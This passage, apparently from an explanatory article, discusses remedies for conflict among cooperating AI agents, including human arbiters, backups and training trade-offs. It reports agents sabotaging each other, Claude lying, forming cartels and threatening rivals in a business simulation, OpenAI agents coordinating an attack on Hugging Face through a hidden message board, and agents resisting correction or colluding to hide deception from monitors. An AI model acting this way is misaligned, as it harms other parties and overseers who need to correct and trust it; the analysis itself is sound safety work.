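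A way to reach a human arbiter would help when agents understand each other but have incompatible instructions. Many agents in the codebase asked for a person to step in, which suggests they would use it. Anthropic did not test whether offering this from the start would have prevented the sabotage. An arbiter may take hours to reply, while agents can overwrite each other's work in seconds, so the system would need to pause the disputed changes until the arbiter responds.

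Backups reduce the amount of trust an agent needs. In El Mir's Stag Hunt, an agent needs a 30% chance that all the others will join in before it does better to hunt the stag. If a backup meant that a failed hunt still earned 2 points instead of none, it would need only 12.5%, because

10q + 2(1 − q) > 3 when q > 1/8

Here q is the chance that all the others join in. An agent that can quickly restore its rows in a shared spreadsheet has less reason to lock anyone out while it finds out what happened. But backups don't protect against every loss, such as a leaked file.

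### The training trade-off

Developers can also try to train agents to judge cooperative signals better, but training against one kind of misreading can produce the opposite kind. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Anderson doesn't separate their effects, so the resistance training may not have been the main cause.

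Anderson also worries that agents under pressure to resist exploitation will hold more tightly to their current goals and become harder for people to correct. This would undermine the human arbiter, because an agent that has learned to treat every request to stand down as a rival's trick might ignore a genuine one.

Training agents to defer has the opposite risk. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes it had made its agents more deferential to other agents by training them to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks. But the agents that found the group's hidden message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. They may have followed their peers because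 the group gave them an excuse, and agents that weren't looking to cheat might have resisted.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a group task would give it a reason to stick to its work. But Anderson expects this to encourage agents to claim credit for others' work and to hide their own so that nobody can steal it. That would bring back the original problem, since an agent can't recognise help that its partner hides.

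Anderson also does not think developers can solve these problems just by adding another model to detect and penalise bad behaviour. If undetected deception still brings a high reward, agents have an incentive to deceive more subtly or to collude in hiding it.
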